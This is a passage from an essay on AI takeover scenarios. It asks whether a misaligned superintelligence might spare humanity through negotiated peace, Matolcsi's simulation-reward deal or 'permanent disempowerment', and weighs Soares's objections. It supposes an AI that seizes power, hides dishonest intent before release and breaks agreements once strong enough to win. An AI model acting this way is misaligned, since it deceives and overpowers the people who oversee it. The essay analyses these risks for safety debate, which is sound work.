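But a negotiated peace could be better for people than death and still leave them much worse off than they are today, or than they would be without the system. The system would never give people more than it would lose by fighting them. If it were sure to win, and a war would destroy 4% of what it wanted, people could get at most 4%. They would have reason to accept far less, because the alternative would be death.

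Barnett has suggested that people might still be well off with a very small share of the world's output. A share of 0.01% would at first support only about 800,000 people at today's average standard of living. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the same share would equal everything the world produces now. That growth would take about 56 years at 18% a year, the fastest rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

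The main difficulty for people is surviving until then. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third. People would need most of their land just when it would be most useful for the system's own expansion.

The system would also have more reason to break the agreement as it grew stronger. Suppose it had promised people 1% of its resources. It would do better to keep the promise this year if it would lose 4% of its resources in a war, but to attack in ten years if it would then lose only 0.001%. People might build a device that destroyed valuable resources if the system attacked them, but the device would have to keep working as the system became more capable every year.

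People would have more leverage before they released the system, because they could refuse to release it unless it promised them half of everything it later acquired. Soares objects that this works only if they can tell whether it would keep the promise. If honest and dishonest systems looked the same, people would release both, and the dishonest one would keep everything. Anyone who understood an artificial mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that was on their side from the start.

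### Rewards from far away

Someone else who cares about people might pay the system to spare them. For example, aliens buy records of humanity in a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, although the people have already died by then.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a deal that could protect living people. Suppose that in some possible futures people build an aligned superintelligence, settle much of the universe, and then run many realistic simulations of societies about to lose control of an AI. They give the simulated AI ten planets in the real universe if it lets its humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and at most a server to run on if it harms them.

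An AI that had really taken over couldn't rule out that it was in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. If it wanted as many planets as possible, it should spare people whenever it put the chance that it was in such a simulation above 1 in 11.

The true price might be much higher than one planet. Delaying expansion by a month to keep Earth habitable would lose about a third of a galaxy. Let s be the chance that people succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, C what a misaligned one gives up by sparing people, and T the total that the successful people pay to all their simulated AIs. If the AI works out its odds by counting copies of itself, the deal is worthwhile for it when

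sT > (1 − s)C

| Chance that people succeed | Total they must pay, if sparing people loses a third of a galaxy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | A third of a galaxy |
| 1 in 100 | 33 galaxies |
| 1 in a million | About 333,000 galaxies |
| 1 in 100 billion | About 33 billion galaxies, more than are within reach |

So the proposal could still work if more had to be offered in exchange, unless success is extremely unlikely. Soares suspects it might be. If humanity were 75 lucky coin flips away from success, the chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the people who succeeded would struggle to get the others even one star. Matolcsi doubts the odds are anywhere near that bad. He also argues for measuring the chance from 200 years ago, when more futures were still possible.

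Soares asks why anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to humans, when they could reward making corkscrews or anything else. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have more reason than most to simulate this period. Soares also doubts that these descendants could guess what every possible AI wanted. But they could watch what each simulated AI did and reward it with planets to use as it liked, provided it didn't torture anyone.

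Another objection is that the successful people might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi replies that only a few of them would need to give any up, and he intends to be one of them.

Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, partly because no simulation could contain as much computing power. Matolcsi's offer therefore requires the AI to alter itself, before it is capable enough to check whether its world is real, so that it can never harm people. This may be the weakest part of the plan, because the AI would have to commit permanently for a reward that nobody can show it. It would be relying largely on what people say they would do in a future they may never reach.

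The terms also affect how good the result would be. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets if it left everyone alone, and ten more if it improved life on Earth in ways the residents didn't object to. He would still give it two if it killed most people but let some live in freedom.

He would ask for much more from an AI that wanted only to survive. The AI would have to create a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power, and in return he would guarantee its survival. That deal could leave people better off than if nobody had built the system, whereas the basic deal mostly preserves what they already have.

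### Living well with no say

Several of these hopes lead to a future in which people live comfortably but never again decide what happens to humanity. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls this outcome "permanent disempowerment" and describes it as a likely result of building AI on the current course.

The author expects people to live well because an advanced superintelligence, unlike a farmer, would have nothing to extract from them. If it kept people anyway, it would be for their sake, much as humans might spare a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if that were easy and safe.

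Supporters can point out that one star would be plenty for everyone alive now. At the comfortable standard worked out earlier, the Sun's output could support about a trillion times today's population. People could have excellent medicine and perhaps very long lives. Many would care far more about that and their families' survival than about who controlled distant galaxies.

Others see it as an enormous loss, because humanity could otherwise have had billions of galaxies. People who wanted to become something as capable as the ruling AIs might never get the resources. In the very distant future, a civilisation with one star's worth of matter would also run out of energy long before one with a galaxy's worth. And people would have no remedy if the system's attitude to them changed.

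Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could wait 1,000 years to build a superintelligence safely and lose very little of its long-term future. But everyone alive today would probably die before then, so someone who mainly wants people living now to live longer might accept permanent disempowerment rather than wait that long. They would still have to weigh the chance that a superintelligence would kill those same people when it took over.

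Commenters on the post doubted that the arrangement would be stable. One pointed out that the system would let people die out if it valued them slightly less, and would share power with them if it valued them slightly more.

The author also acknowledges that a stingy system could let everyone die and restart humanity later from stored data, which would not benefit anyone alive today.

### Would it still want us?

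We can test any claimed upside the same way, by asking whether it depends on someone caring about people themselves or on people being the best means to something else. A system for which people are only a means will probably find something that serves its purpose better, as Yudkowsky and Soares's symmetry-loving AI would.

| Claimed upside | Who cares about the people themselves? | What could end it |
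|---|---|---|
| The system pays people for their work | Nobody | Machines that take fewer resources |
| It finds people interesting | Nobody | Something more interesting |
| It gives people good lives so that it can study them | Nobody | The end of the research |
| It makes peace to avoid a war | Nobody | Enough strength to win easily |
| Distant buyers reward it for sparing people | The buyers | The system stops expecting payment |
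| It cares about people slightly | The system | A stronger preference or a change in its goals |

The distant buyers are a mixed case. The system would treat people as a means to a reward, but it couldn't replace them with robots if the buyers insisted on living humans and could check. People would be safe as long as the system believed those buyers existed.

A benefit can pass the test and still end early or become a harm. If a superintelligence cured ageing because healthy people work harder, the benefit would end when it had better workers. If it cured ageing because it wanted people to have long lives, the benefit could continue after they stopped being useful. But if it wanted long lives too strongly, it could keep people alive while they suffered, like the man in the near miss who is kept alive for 300 years.
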